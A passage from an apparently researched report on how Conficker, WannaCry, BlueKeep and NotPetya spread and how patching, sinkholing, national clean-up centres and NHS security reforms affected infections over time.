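But this problem shrank as people replaced their computers. By early 2006 nearly every new Windows XP machine came with SP2, and later versions of Windows kept the firewall on. The redesign cut the inflow n of machines that a worm could infect, so the vulnerable population fell over the years as owners bought new PCs, even if they took no other precautions and had forgotten Blaster.

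The lack of action by other vendors also mattered less because most desktop computers ran Windows. On those computers, the firewall protected other companies' programs too. It did not protect servers and devices that ran other systems, and even with a firewall, a server has to accept connections from unknown computers.

A more serious limitation is that a safe design still needs maintenance. Microsoft found that in the two years after it stopped supporting SP2, infections on SP2 machines rose by 66% compared with SP3, the next service pack, which still received patches. The firewall hadn't changed, but it couldn't protect people who opened a malicious file or website in an unpatched program.

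The new defences were also weaker inside organisations. Andersen and Abella explain that administrators who wanted to manage PCs remotely had to open firewall port 445, which file sharing also uses. Microsoft reported that at the end of 2009, computers on company networks were much more likely to encounter worms than other computers. By then, Conficker had tested the redesign much more severely by exploiting another flaw in the Server service.

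## Conficker, 2008 to the present: cooperation that worked and a clean-up that did not

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency patch for another flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and four weeks later a worm called Conficker began using it. A year after that, between five and thirteen million computers were infected, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The review, written for the US Department of Homeland Security, was based on interviews with 15 people who had fought the worm.

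### Past the patch and the firewall

The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Some owners couldn't get it. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of material about the worm, notes that Microsoft issued no patch for Windows XP machines without Service Pack 2.

The default Windows firewall could protect an unpatched machine, but office computers often have to accept file-sharing traffic from one another, and the first version of Conficker spread especially well inside company networks. On Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, it didn't need an account on the machine it was attacking.

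The redesign of Windows may have slowed the worm down. On 20 November the research institute SRI saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break into its monitoring network, most of them probably carrying older worms. Fifteen hours after that number began to rise, it had reached 115,000. That implies a doubling time of at most three hours, compared with nine minutes for Blaster. But Conficker also limited its own network traffic to avoid detection, so firewalls can't explain all of the difference.

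Version B, released on 29 December, could also spread to patched machines, by guessing weak passwords on shared folders and by copying itself to USB drives, which people then carried past the firewall. People who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. The worm also switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, so an infected machine was less likely than before to get the patch.

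### Cutting off the controllers

Conficker's author was building a botnet, a set of infected machines that an attacker controls together. Every day each machine calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The author could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one of the names, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, so they could register the names first. They pointed the names at sinkholes, which are servers that receive the calls infected machines make to their controller and let defenders count those machines. The security company FireEye had used the same method against a spam botnet called Srizbi in late 2008, but it ran out of money for the effort after about two weeks and the criminals regained control.

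The effort against Conficker nearly had the same problem. In January 2009 one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. It asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN waived its fees, and the companies that run .com, .org and other large domains agreed to block the names. On 12 February Microsoft announced the coalition, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

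Within weeks the author released version C, which drew on 50,000 names a day spread over more than 100 national domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations running those domains to cooperate before the new lists took effect on 1 April. Most cooperated, but ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that some would not block names without a court order. Meanwhile, members failed to register two or three names on the older, shorter lists, and more machines upgraded to version C. In all, nearly a million machines upgraded.

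Version C's domain names were harder to block but less useful to the worm's author. Each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so one missed name would have let the author reach about 1% of the machines running version C that day. Versions A and B each had their own list of 250, and one missed name on either list could let the author reach almost every online machine running that version. This helps explain why many members thought blocking the older versions mattered more.

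Newspapers and television warned of a disaster on 1 April, but nothing happened. A week later the worm's author updated the version C machines directly from one to another, which blocking domain names couldn't stop, and installed a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the fake product, for $50 to $100 each. Only about a million machines had version C, so most buyers must have got the product some other way.

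### Two reviews of the working group

All but one of the people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. The effort did keep Conficker's author away from millions of machines, but it is less certain that this prevented an attack, because nobody knows what the author planned. Some members suspected that the publicity had scared the author off, and a few thought the whole botnet was a diversion.

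The interviewees were much harsher about the effort to clean infected machines. One called it an "absolute failure", and another thought it had been impossible from the start. The volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs, also wore themselves out. Asked whether they could have handled two such worms at once, one said that the criminal botnet Zeus had grown so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker". They also complained that the US government took information from the group and gave little back.

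Piscitello calls the containment "temporary" and says blocking domain names "does not scale", because an attacker can add names to the list far more easily than defenders can recruit another country. The response also relied on personal contacts, and some of the official contact details for national domains were wrong.

### Six years of sinkhole data

The worm's author seems to have abandoned the botnet after mid-2009, but the infected machines kept contacting the sinkholes. The sinkhole logs gave researchers an unusually good record of how fast people clean up a worm when no attacker is interfering. Asghari and colleagues analysed the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries.

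The researchers first had to account for changing addresses. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. They instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour, divided by the country's broadband subscriptions. They also removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures, and left out India and Malaysia because the counts there were too unreliable.

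They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country's figures. Up to the peak, the number of infected machines follows the same logistic growth that fitted Code Red. From then on, it falls by a constant percentage each week:

bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t−t_P))

Here H is the height of the peak, t_P its date and γ the weekly decay rate. The researchers had tried standard epidemic models, but the simplest assumes that a cleaned machine can't be reinfected, and Conficker often reinfected machines. The two-part curve fitted well everywhere, with R² between 0.95 and 1.

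Infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch and about 20 months after the scare of April 2009. The scare may have persuaded owners of uninfected machines to patch, which a sinkhole can't detect, but it didn't stop the number of infected machines from growing.

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, which is a fall of 37% a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)) and a half-life of about 77 weeks (ln 2/0.009). By contrast, among the owners who patched their web servers before the Slapper worm, the number left to patch halved about every six days.

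| Country's decay | Fall per year | Half-life | Time to reach 1% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (γ = 0.005) | 23% | 139 weeks | 18 years |
| Median (γ = 0.009) | 37% | 77 weeks | 10 years |
| Fast (γ = 0.0133) | 50% | 52 weeks | 7 years |

Nearly a million machines still had Conficker in 2014. Infections declined smoothly in most countries, and the decline began before mid-2011, when police arrested people connected with the fake antivirus sales, so neither the arrests nor any single campaign seems to have caused it.

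These rates are net of new infections, so owners may have been cleaning machines faster than the rates show. Version C fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, a loss of about 3% a week, while versions A and B stayed roughly level. The Rendon Group describes version C as having no way to infect new machines, although Piscitello describes it as having one. If the Rendon Group is right, people were removing the worm fairly quickly in 2009, and versions A and B stayed level because they kept infecting other machines.

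### National clean-up centres

Several governments and industry bodies had set up national anti-botnet centres. These centres collect data on infected machines and pass it to internet providers, which warn their customers. Germany's centre, launched in 2010, also offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the Netherlands had similar programmes, and Finland had had a warning system since 2005.

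Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than the others. A difference in decay rates at least as large as the one they measured would turn up about half the time even if the centres had no effect (p = 0.54). With so few centres, the test could easily miss a modest benefit, and staff in Germany said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened. Even so, a large effect on clean-up should have been visible.

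The centres worked mainly through home internet providers, whose networks held most of the infected machines, so they were focusing on the right networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the Conficker data, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had a controller.

There is limited evidence from the Netherlands that providers can make a difference. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own clean-up programmes. Home providers' networks held 72% of Dutch infections in 2010 but only 37% in 2013, which means that the proportion of infections remaining was less than a quarter as high on those networks as on other Dutch networks. In countries without centres, the home providers' share fell only from 81% to 75%. This is only one country, but the Dutch networks compared were under the same laws and had the same news coverage,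 unlike those in the international test.

Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their machines but were soon reinfected. Both providers still had relatively low infection peaks, which the researchers take as a sign that the warnings helped.

Ignoring a botnet without a controller was a mistake, because its machines were open to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, over six weeks in late 2014. About 284,000 (15%) of the 1.9 million GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's data. That figure may be too high, because two machines can have the same address on different days. Comparing the lists day by day reduces the overlap to 6%, which is still high for two infections that were each rare among broadband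 subscribers.

### Which countries had the most infections

The peak ranged from about 0.01% of broadband subscriptions in some countries to more than 1% in others. The true shares were higher, because an hourly count misses computers that are switched off. Countries where more people used Windows XP or Vista had higher peaks. After allowing for that, Asghari and colleagues explained 78% of the remaining variation with two national traits, software piracy and an index of how developed a country's computing and communications are.

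Piracy was more strongly associated with infection than development was. A country one standard deviation above the average for piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user at the peak as a country one standard deviation below it, with development held equal. The same comparison between low and high development gave a factor of 2.2. People with pirated Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft would disable their copy, although Microsoft did offer them security patches. The data can't prove that turning off updates caused the infections, but it is a plausible explanation, and it suggests that automatic updates did more to limit infections than the clean-up centres did.

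Neither trait indicates how fast a country cleaned up after the peak. Belarus, for example, had the fastest decay and a peak well above the median. The researchers compared decay with how quickly people stopped using XP and Vista, and found only a weak correlation (0.26). In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than those versions of Windows, so its victims were replacing their computers more slowly than other people. Waiting for old machines to wear out would therefore take longer than sales of new computers suggested.

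### Hospitals, factories and a nuclear plant

Later counts are hard to compare with the sinkhole's. The security company Trend Micro tallied more than a million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop (2017), but such a tally depends partly on who the company's customers are. The worm had almost gone from British university networks by February 2014, when Jisc, which runs those networks, switched off its own Conficker monitoring because it was producing only "a handful of alerts each day" (Jisc, 2014). Jisc continued to pass on reports from outside.

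The machines still infected are often ones their owners can't easily update. The Rendon Group had already found Conficker on computers attached to hospital equipment, and USB drives reinfected those computers after staff cleaned them. In 2016 the worm turned up at Germany's Gundremmingen nuclear power station, the subject of Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The most recent evidence comes from factories and utilities. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes what the industrial security company Dragos finds when clients first monitor their control networks. Older plants commonly have between 10 and 70 different infections, and Conficker is among the most frequent. The paper gives no worldwide total, and companies that hire Dragos are more likely than most to be infected.

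Their explanation for Conficker's survival is convincing. A refinery may expect a control system from 2003 to last for decades. Installing a patch can require the manufacturer's approval and a shutdown that comes only once or twice a year. Blocking the file-sharing traffic that the worm uses can leave operators unable to monitor the process. Current antivirus products won't run on the oldest machines. Even after a successful clean-up, a contractor may bring the worm back on a laptop or USB drive.

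Nobody controls these infections any more, but they still use up memory and network capacity, and Dragos has dealt with cases in which old malware made ageing systems fail and disrupted operations. A badly planned clean-up can be worse, and *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post introducing the paper, mentions mistakes that almost put companies out of business. Carhart and Hoff therefore accept leaving the worm in place at some plants for now, if managers record the decision and monitor the machines.

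### A model for later takedowns?

Senki credits the working group with changing how the industry organises its response to malware. Its archive includes statements from the group's own leaders, so this isn't an independent verdict, but it has some support. By 2010 newer groups were already copying the working group's division into small teams for tasks such as analysing code and registering names. ICANN and the companies that run general domains such as .com had also created a formal procedure for waiving contract rules during an attack. A permanent emergency team for the domain name system was still a proposal when Piscitello wrote.

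Permanent staff now do the work that wore out volunteers in 2009. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation founded in 2004 and an early member of the group, runs sinkholes and its own registrar for holding malicious domain names. Shadowserver (2025) reports that it sent free daily warnings to more than 9,000 organisations and to 201 national response teams in 2024. The direct recipients' networks held 49% of the internet's older-style (IPv4) addresses, up from 36% three years earlier. This is a lasting institutional improvement, and it covers many flaws, not just Conficker's. It still depends on donors, and Britain's foreign ministry had committed money for the core services, but only until March 2025.

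It is harder to say how much of this is due to Conficker. FireEye had already shown with Srizbi that defenders could capture a botnet's domain names, and Shadowserver existed before the worm. Because of Conficker, defenders probably learned to do this on a global scale, made contacts and gained a precedent for the fee waivers a few years sooner than they otherwise would have.

Police now lead many of the largest operations, but in 2009 they mostly followed the volunteers' mailing lists. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) describes the latest round of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal malware, in which police seized 235 servers and 257 domain names in November 2026. Some operations also clean victims' machines. In 2009 Rodney Joffe, who later chaired the Conficker group, complained that laws against running programs on other people's computers also stopped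 defenders from disabling malware there. In August 2023 the FBI, with a court order, deleted the Qakbot malware from infected computers without waiting for their owners to act. Qakbot's operators had recorded more than 700,000 infections over four years. Shadowserver sent out details so that the owners could check their machines for other malware.

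## WannaCry, May 2017: hospitals, old machines and a close watch on what changed

WannaCry, the next worm after Conficker to reach machines all over the world, also spread through Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already found the flaw it used, written an exploit for it called EternalBlue, and kept both secret. According to The Washington Post, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and WannaCry began using it on 12 May. Owners had had 59 days to patch, more than twice as long as before Code Red or Blaster.

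WannaCry carried ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. An infected machine attacked others on its network and at random internet addresses by sending malformed requests over SMBv1, the oldest version of the Windows file-sharing protocol. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the chief information officer for England's health and care system, cites Europol's count of more than 230,000 infected computers in at least 150 countries within a day. Renault and Nissan stopped production at some plants.

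Each new copy of the worm first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the domain and registered it the same day, intending to use it as a sinkhole. He learned only afterwards that registering it had stopped the worm from locking more machines. But this "kill switch" protected only machines that could reach the domain, and it did not patch them.

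Other attackers had used EternalBlue more quietly. The security company Proofpoint found that malware called Adylkuzz had been spreading with the same exploit since at least early May, using victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. It blocked file sharing on each machine to keep other malware out, which may have protected some of them against WannaCry for as long as the block stayed in place.

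### The warnings before the worm

The National Health Service (NHS) in England is the best-documented victim of any worm because official reviews followed what happened there for years, although WannaCry did not specifically target it. In 2017 the NHS had 236 trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and community services, and about 7,500 family doctors' (GP) practices.

*Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists repeated warnings to trusts and the health department before the attack. In 2014 the department and the Cabinet Office told trusts to have "robust plans" for moving off Windows XP by April 2015. In July 2016 two official reviews warned the department that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records, but the department did not formally respond until July 2017, two months after the worm. NHS Digital, the service's national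 technology body, sent alerts about the Microsoft patch in March and late April 2017.

But NHS Digital could not order a trust to do anything, and nobody checked whether trusts had acted on its alerts. It had inspected security at 88 trusts that volunteered, and none passed. Its own review found that the trusts following its advice mostly had fairly mature security already. Rescorla had found the same pattern among web servers in 2002.

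Some trusts had already been attacked as well as warned. Barts in London, one of the biggest, had suffered an earlier infection, and a ransomware attack in October 2016 had forced Northern Lincolnshire and Goole to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry infected both, so a recent, milder attack had not protected them. Two trusts are too few to calculate an infection rate, and the office does not report how many previously attacked trusts escaped WannaCry.

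### Why the patch hadn't reached the machines

The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Early accounts had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated, but XP ran on about 5% of the NHS's machines, compared with more than 90% for Windows 7. Tests by the security company Kryptos Logic later showed that the worm usually crashed XP machines without infecting them.

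Home users of Windows 7 mostly received the patch automatically. Large organisations usually test updates first, so someone has to approve the patch before it is installed. Trusts that had merged were also trying to run many versions of Windows together. This may be why infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more staff than the median trust. Inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership had no clear relationship with infection.

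Some medical equipment, including MRI scanners and blood analysers, had XP built in. Hospitals could not update it without help from the manufacturer, whose support was often poor. They could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network, but staff would then have had to carry results by hand.

Both reviews found that better-managed firewalls would have kept the worm out of even unpatched trusts. These included firewalls between each organisation and N3, the private network linking NHS sites. Once the worm was inside an office network, the redesigned Windows firewall could do little to stop it, just as it had done little against Conficker.

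Smart writes that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied the patch. His source says only that every *infected* organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Of the 80 trusts, 46 reported disruption without reporting an infection, and some of those may have applied the patch.

### Lost appointments and a lucky Friday

The worm locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices and infected 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts had disruptions because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or because they shared data with an infected trust. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere, and trusts cancelled urgent appointments for at least 139 people with possible cancer. Nobody reported any harm to patients.

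NHS England counted 6,912 of the 19,494 appointments usually reported as lost, and estimated the rest from the normal ratio of follow-up appointments to first appointments. Nobody counted lost GP appointments. The cost is even less certain. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts it at £92 million, including £72 million for repairing computers in the weeks afterwards. The department had only a few anecdotal reports of actual costs, so it estimated the £72 million from the size of each organisation and how badly it was disrupted.

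The attack could easily have been worse. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England thinks is because the worm reached those regions before Hutchins registered the domain. By mid-September another 21 trusts had contacted the domain, some perhaps because of infections that the kill switch had made harmless. *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the worm a "wake-up call" and said the NHS was lucky that it struck on a Friday afternoon in summer.

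### XP was already on its way out

Central patching was quick after the outbreak. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 GP practices had the patch, and a week after the attack every infected practice was running again. Some practices needed an engineer to visit because nobody could update their machines remotely.

Microsoft immediately offered everyone a patch for XP, which it had already written for customers who paid for extended support. That was the right decision in an emergency, but free patches also weaken one reason for replacing an old system. Microsoft has since done the same.

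Figures on NHS devices show no sign that WannaCry made trusts retire XP any faster. Smart reports that XP's share of these devices fell from 18% to 1.8% in the 18 months to January 2018. WannaCry struck about ten months into that period, when the share was already down to about 5%. The share shrank by about 12% a month both before and after the attack. The 5% figure is rounded and may cover slightly different equipment, so a modest acceleration is possible.

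The move to Windows 10 is easier to connect with the worm. In April 2018 the department bought licences for the whole service, and by the autumn of 2019 trusts had moved over half a million devices. Trusts would have had to move anyway, because Microsoft was due to end support for Windows 7 in January 2020, but the national deal probably made the move cheaper and brought it forward somewhat.

### Money and monitoring

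The NHS took its first £21 million for cybersecurity from a programme to replace paper records and spent it on major trauma centres and ambulance services, according to Digital Health's *Review confirms money was diverted from paperless fund to cybersecurity* (2018). Spending on local security reached £61 million in the first year, and the department promised another £150 million over the next three years.

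Nine years after WannaCry, the national programme was spending more than it had in its first year, at least before inflation. The health minister Merron (2025), in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, gave spending of £37.6 million for the previous year. That was below the average for the earlier years from 2017, when spending totalled £338 million, or about £48 million a year. Spending then doubled to £75 million in 2025/26, according to Gill (2026), in *NHS*, another written answer. More recent attacks probably had more to do with that increase than memories of 2017.

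The clearest lasting change is central monitoring of NHS machines. In May 2017 the department could not tell which trusts had installed a patch, and criminal investigators had to collect basic information site by site. By September 2019 over a million NHS devices had software that reports suspicious activity and missing patches to a national operations centre. Gill puts the number at 1.8 million in 2026. The monitoring works for any flaw, not only the one WannaCry used.

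Since May 2018 the department has also had legal powers to demand information from trusts and fine them for serious security failures. WannaCry did not cause this change, because the powers came from a directive the EU adopted in July 2016. The ten data security standards that trusts now follow also date from July 2016, and NHS England had written them into its 2017/18 contracts before the attack. WannaCry more likely made trusts and ministers take existing rules seriously.

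### Nine years of inspections

Whether trusts then met the standards is hard to follow, because the test kept changing.

| Period | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2017 | Voluntary on-site inspection | 0 of 88 trusts passed |
| Early 2018 | On-site inspection | 0 of 200 trusts passed |
| 2018/19 | Self-assessment, all health and care bodies | 97% of over 27,000 met the standards |
| July 2024 | Self-assessment, trusts | 172 trusts (82%) met the standards |
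| 2024/25 onwards | Tougher framework for large bodies | Not comparable with earlier years |

The 2018 result looks worse than it was. Computer Weekly reported that Rob Shaw of NHS Digital told MPs that trusts had not "done nothing". He blamed the result on the effort needed to reach the required standard, Cyber Essentials Plus, across such a complicated set of machines. Because every trust inspected failed, the result can't show whether any were improving. In the same year the department found that trusts were making good progress on staff and procedures but were struggling with the technology.

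The 97% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of those 27,000 organisations were much smaller than a trust and they assessed themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2019) mentions that NHS Digital was challenging organisations whose evidence didn't support their claims.

In September 2024 trusts moved to a framework from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit 2024-25 for large NHS Organisations* warned that the framework raised the requirements and that some organisations would need time to meet them. NHS England kept the first results off its public website for July 2025 so that organisations falling short could agree improvement plans, according to its *24-25 Data Security and Protection Toolkit Status for large NHS Organisations* (2025). Those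 still below the standard had to update their plans by the end of the year.

Some trusts did fairly well. HTN's *University Hospitals of Liverpool Group significant progress on DSPT requirements* reports that one Liverpool trust met 38 of 41 requirements, though auditors still wanted it to improve how it handled suppliers, logins and vulnerabilities. But almost a third of the trusts using a new national data platform missed the minimum standards in one year, according to HSJ's *FDP trusts failed to meet data security requirements*.

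Nine years after WannaCry, the NHS still did not take prompt patching for granted. In *Board and executive assurance*, a letter sent ahead of the June 2026 assessments, NHS England asks trust boards to set and enforce deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. The letter also announces binding policies from September 2026 on matters that include high-severity alerts, and requirements that tighten every year until 2030. These measures are much more durable than the rush to patch in May 2017.

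### Attacks through suppliers

The worst later disruptions came through companies that serve the NHS. In August 2022 ransomware took down systems at Advanced, a software company whose products supported the NHS 111 telephone advice line and patient records. Britain's data protection regulator later fined the company £3.07 million after finding that the attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication, a second check beyond the password. In June 2024 another group attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Two trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations over the following months. In 2025 one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

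England lost perhaps 19,500 appointments to WannaCry. Two trusts later lost more than half that number to an attack on one laboratory company, which patching at the hospitals would not have prevented. This isn't evidence that the post-WannaCry work failed at what it was meant to do, since the laboratory attack was not a worm spreading through trusts' own computers. But hospitals had come to depend on outside systems, and the early money went mainly to securing their own systems.

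The department had already used its new powers in 2019 to hold some critical private providers to the same standards as trusts. A broader effort to secure suppliers came only after the Synnovis attack, with a charter in May 2025 listing eight basic measures that the NHS expects of them. Merron said that a planned law would better protect the supply chain.

### Factories and an old protocol

WannaCry kept infecting unpatched machines outside the NHS. In March 2018 it reached Boeing, where a senior engineer warned in a memo that it might disrupt aircraft production. The company soon said only a few machines were affected. In August 2018 a variant shut down factories at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, after staff connected a new tool to the network without first scanning it for malware. TSMC's machines ran Windows 7 and still lacked a patch released 17 months earlier. The company first estimated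 the damage at about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

The kill-switch domain also worked as the sinkhole Hutchins had wanted. In one week of December 2018, Kryptos Logic, which ran the domain, saw connections from about 630,000 addresses in 194 countries. Changing addresses inflate this count too, but a great many machines must still have been infected 19 months after the outbreak. Their files were safe as long as the domain stayed online.

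From October 2017, Microsoft also stopped including the server part of SMBv1, the protocol WannaCry had attacked, by default in new installations of Windows 10. The change owed little to WannaCry. Microsoft had declared the protocol obsolete years earlier, and its file-sharing manager, Ned Pyle, had publicly urged customers to stop using it in September 2016. The worm probably did make it easier for Microsoft to go ahead with a change that broke old printers and storage devices that still needed SMBv1.

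Like the firewall in Windows XP SP2, the new default reduced the number of newly exposed machines but did not change existing ones. In May 2019 Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, still listed around a million machines with SMBv1 exposed. Not all of them were vulnerable, because some did not run Windows and patched computers can still use the protocol, but there was hardly ever a good reason to expose it.

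McDonald, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, cite Microsoft's estimate that in 2019 about 60% of Windows Server installations, or some 24 million, were the 2008 version, which had less than a year of support left. They point out that companies dislike taking down the servers that control everyone's logins even for a security update, let alone a new operating system.

### Should governments keep flaws secret?

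Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He wanted governments to report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. NotPetya's use of the same exploit six weeks later strengthened his case.

Intelligence agencies reply that secret flaws let them spy on hostile states and terrorists, and that a flaw is fairly safe to keep if nobody else is likely to find it. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In 2017 RAND, a research organisation, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of a typical stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. Neither figure covers theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. The chance that an agency's own security will fail matters at least as much when it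 decides whether to keep a flaw.

After the NSA finally told Microsoft about the flaw, owners had two months to install the patch before WannaCry, which is a short time to update a stock of old machines. This weakens the agencies' best argument from the outbreak, that disclosure did not save the victims. Had the NSA reported the flaw when it began using it, Microsoft would have patched XP routinely, since it supported XP until April 2014. Nearly every computer sold after the patch would have come with the fix, and five years of ordinary replacement would have removed most of the remaining vulnerable machines. Earlier disclosure might have exposed some slow patchers to attack in 2012, for example, but the attackers would have had no finished NSA exploit to copy.

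The debate changed practice a little. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. Britain's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported the flaw later known as BlueKeep to Microsoft, and in January 2020 the NSA for the first time let Microsoft publicly credit it with finding a flaw. According to a US intelligence report, the US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It didn't reveal how many it was still holding, so outsiders can't tell whether the stockpile has shrunk.

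### BlueKeep, a second chance

On 14 May 2019, two years after WannaCry, Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw that could have caused a repeat. It was in the Windows service that lets people control a computer remotely, and an attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by the user. It affected Windows 7 and older versions. Microsoft warned that a worm could use it as WannaCry had used EternalBlue, released patches even for XP, and repeated the warning two weeks later. The NSA issued its own warning in June. The response to BlueKeep therefore helps show whether WannaCry had taught owners to patch quickly.

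Robert Graham, a security researcher, scanned the internet two weeks after the patch and found about 950,000 vulnerable machines. BitSight, a security ratings company, counted about 973,000 on 31 May and 806,000 on 2 July, a fall of 17%.

That decline compares fairly well with the past, though it sounds slow. On Rescorla's pre-worm curve for the OpenSSL flaw of 2002, the number of vulnerable servers fell by only about 8% over the same period, from day 17 to day 49 after the announcement. But Rescorla tested the same servers repeatedly, while BitSight counted whatever was exposed, so its decline includes machines that owners switched off or put behind a firewall. The BitSight figures also leave out the first 17 days, when the keenest owners patch. At most, they suggest that loud warnings in 2019 got a somewhat better response than an ordinary announcement did in 2002.

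Many machines again stayed vulnerable for a long time. In November 2020 Jan Kopriva of the SANS Internet Storm Center used Shodan data to find about 245,000 machines still vulnerable, a quarter of Graham's total. This implies a half-life of about nine months, half the median half-life of Conficker infections. Microsoft had ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in the meantime, so people replacing their computers probably accounted for much of the decline.

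Fewer than one in five trusts replied when the NHS sent out its first high-severity alert after WannaCry, according to HSJ's *Revealed*, although a trust can patch without answering the email. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that getting trusts to act on the alert for BlueKeep took 18 weeks. Three months after BlueKeep, Microsoft patched a similar set of flaws known as DejaBlue, and the same process took three weeks.

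The department credits a new procedure of sending legal demands for information to trusts that didn't reply. That is plausible, and an 18-week process would have been too slow for a worm that, like WannaCry, arrived after eight and a half weeks. But DejaBlue was also an easier case, because it didn't affect XP, the hardest system to patch, and staff had just spent the summer chasing the same trusts about the same service. The results are promising, but two alerts are too few to show a trend.

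No major BlueKeep worm appeared. A working exploit became public in September 2019, and in early November the researcher Kevin Beaumont noticed attackers using it when his decoy machines began to crash. The attackers were installing a cryptocurrency miner, which did not spread by itself.

Hundreds of thousands of exposed machines remained after the patching, more than WannaCry is known to have infected in its first day, so patching alone does not explain why no worm followed. The exploit was unreliable and often crashed its target, whereas WannaCry used a well-tested one from the NSA. Ransomware gangs were also finding it more profitable to break into one company at a time than to release a worm that would make everyone patch, much as Maiffret had argued in 2005. That would not have deterred an attacker who wanted only to cause damage.

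## NotPetya, June 2017: a second attack six weeks later

NotPetya's makers released the worm on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. It looked like ransomware, but they had no means of tracking the keys needed to unlock victims' files, so paying the ransom was useless. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by Federal Reserve economists, describes NotPetya as an attempt by Russian military intelligence, the GRU, to cripple Ukraine's infrastructure.

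NotPetya used the same exploit as WannaCry, EternalBlue, which Microsoft had patched 105 days earlier. Of all the outbreaks, these two come closest to a direct test of whether one attack inoculates networks against the next. If WannaCry had frightened owners into protecting themselves, NotPetya should have had few victims. Instead, it infected machines in at least 64 countries, and Crosignani and colleagues call it the most damaging cyberattack in history.

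### Why the patch was not enough

The worm arrived in a trusted update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The attackers had broken into its maker's systems by mid-April, a month before WannaCry, and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. One victim was the American drug company Merck, whose insurance dispute is the subject of the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck's server in Ukraine checked for M.E.Doc updates automatically and so received the backdoor. No Windows patch could have prevented that, and users who updated M.E.Doc promptly were at more risk than those who didn't.

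Inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue to take over unpatched Windows machines, and it used Mimikatz, a freely available tool, to find administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. With such a password, the worm could log in to other machines as the administrator, even if they were patched. The Morris worm had used guessed passwords and trusted links in much the same way in 1988.

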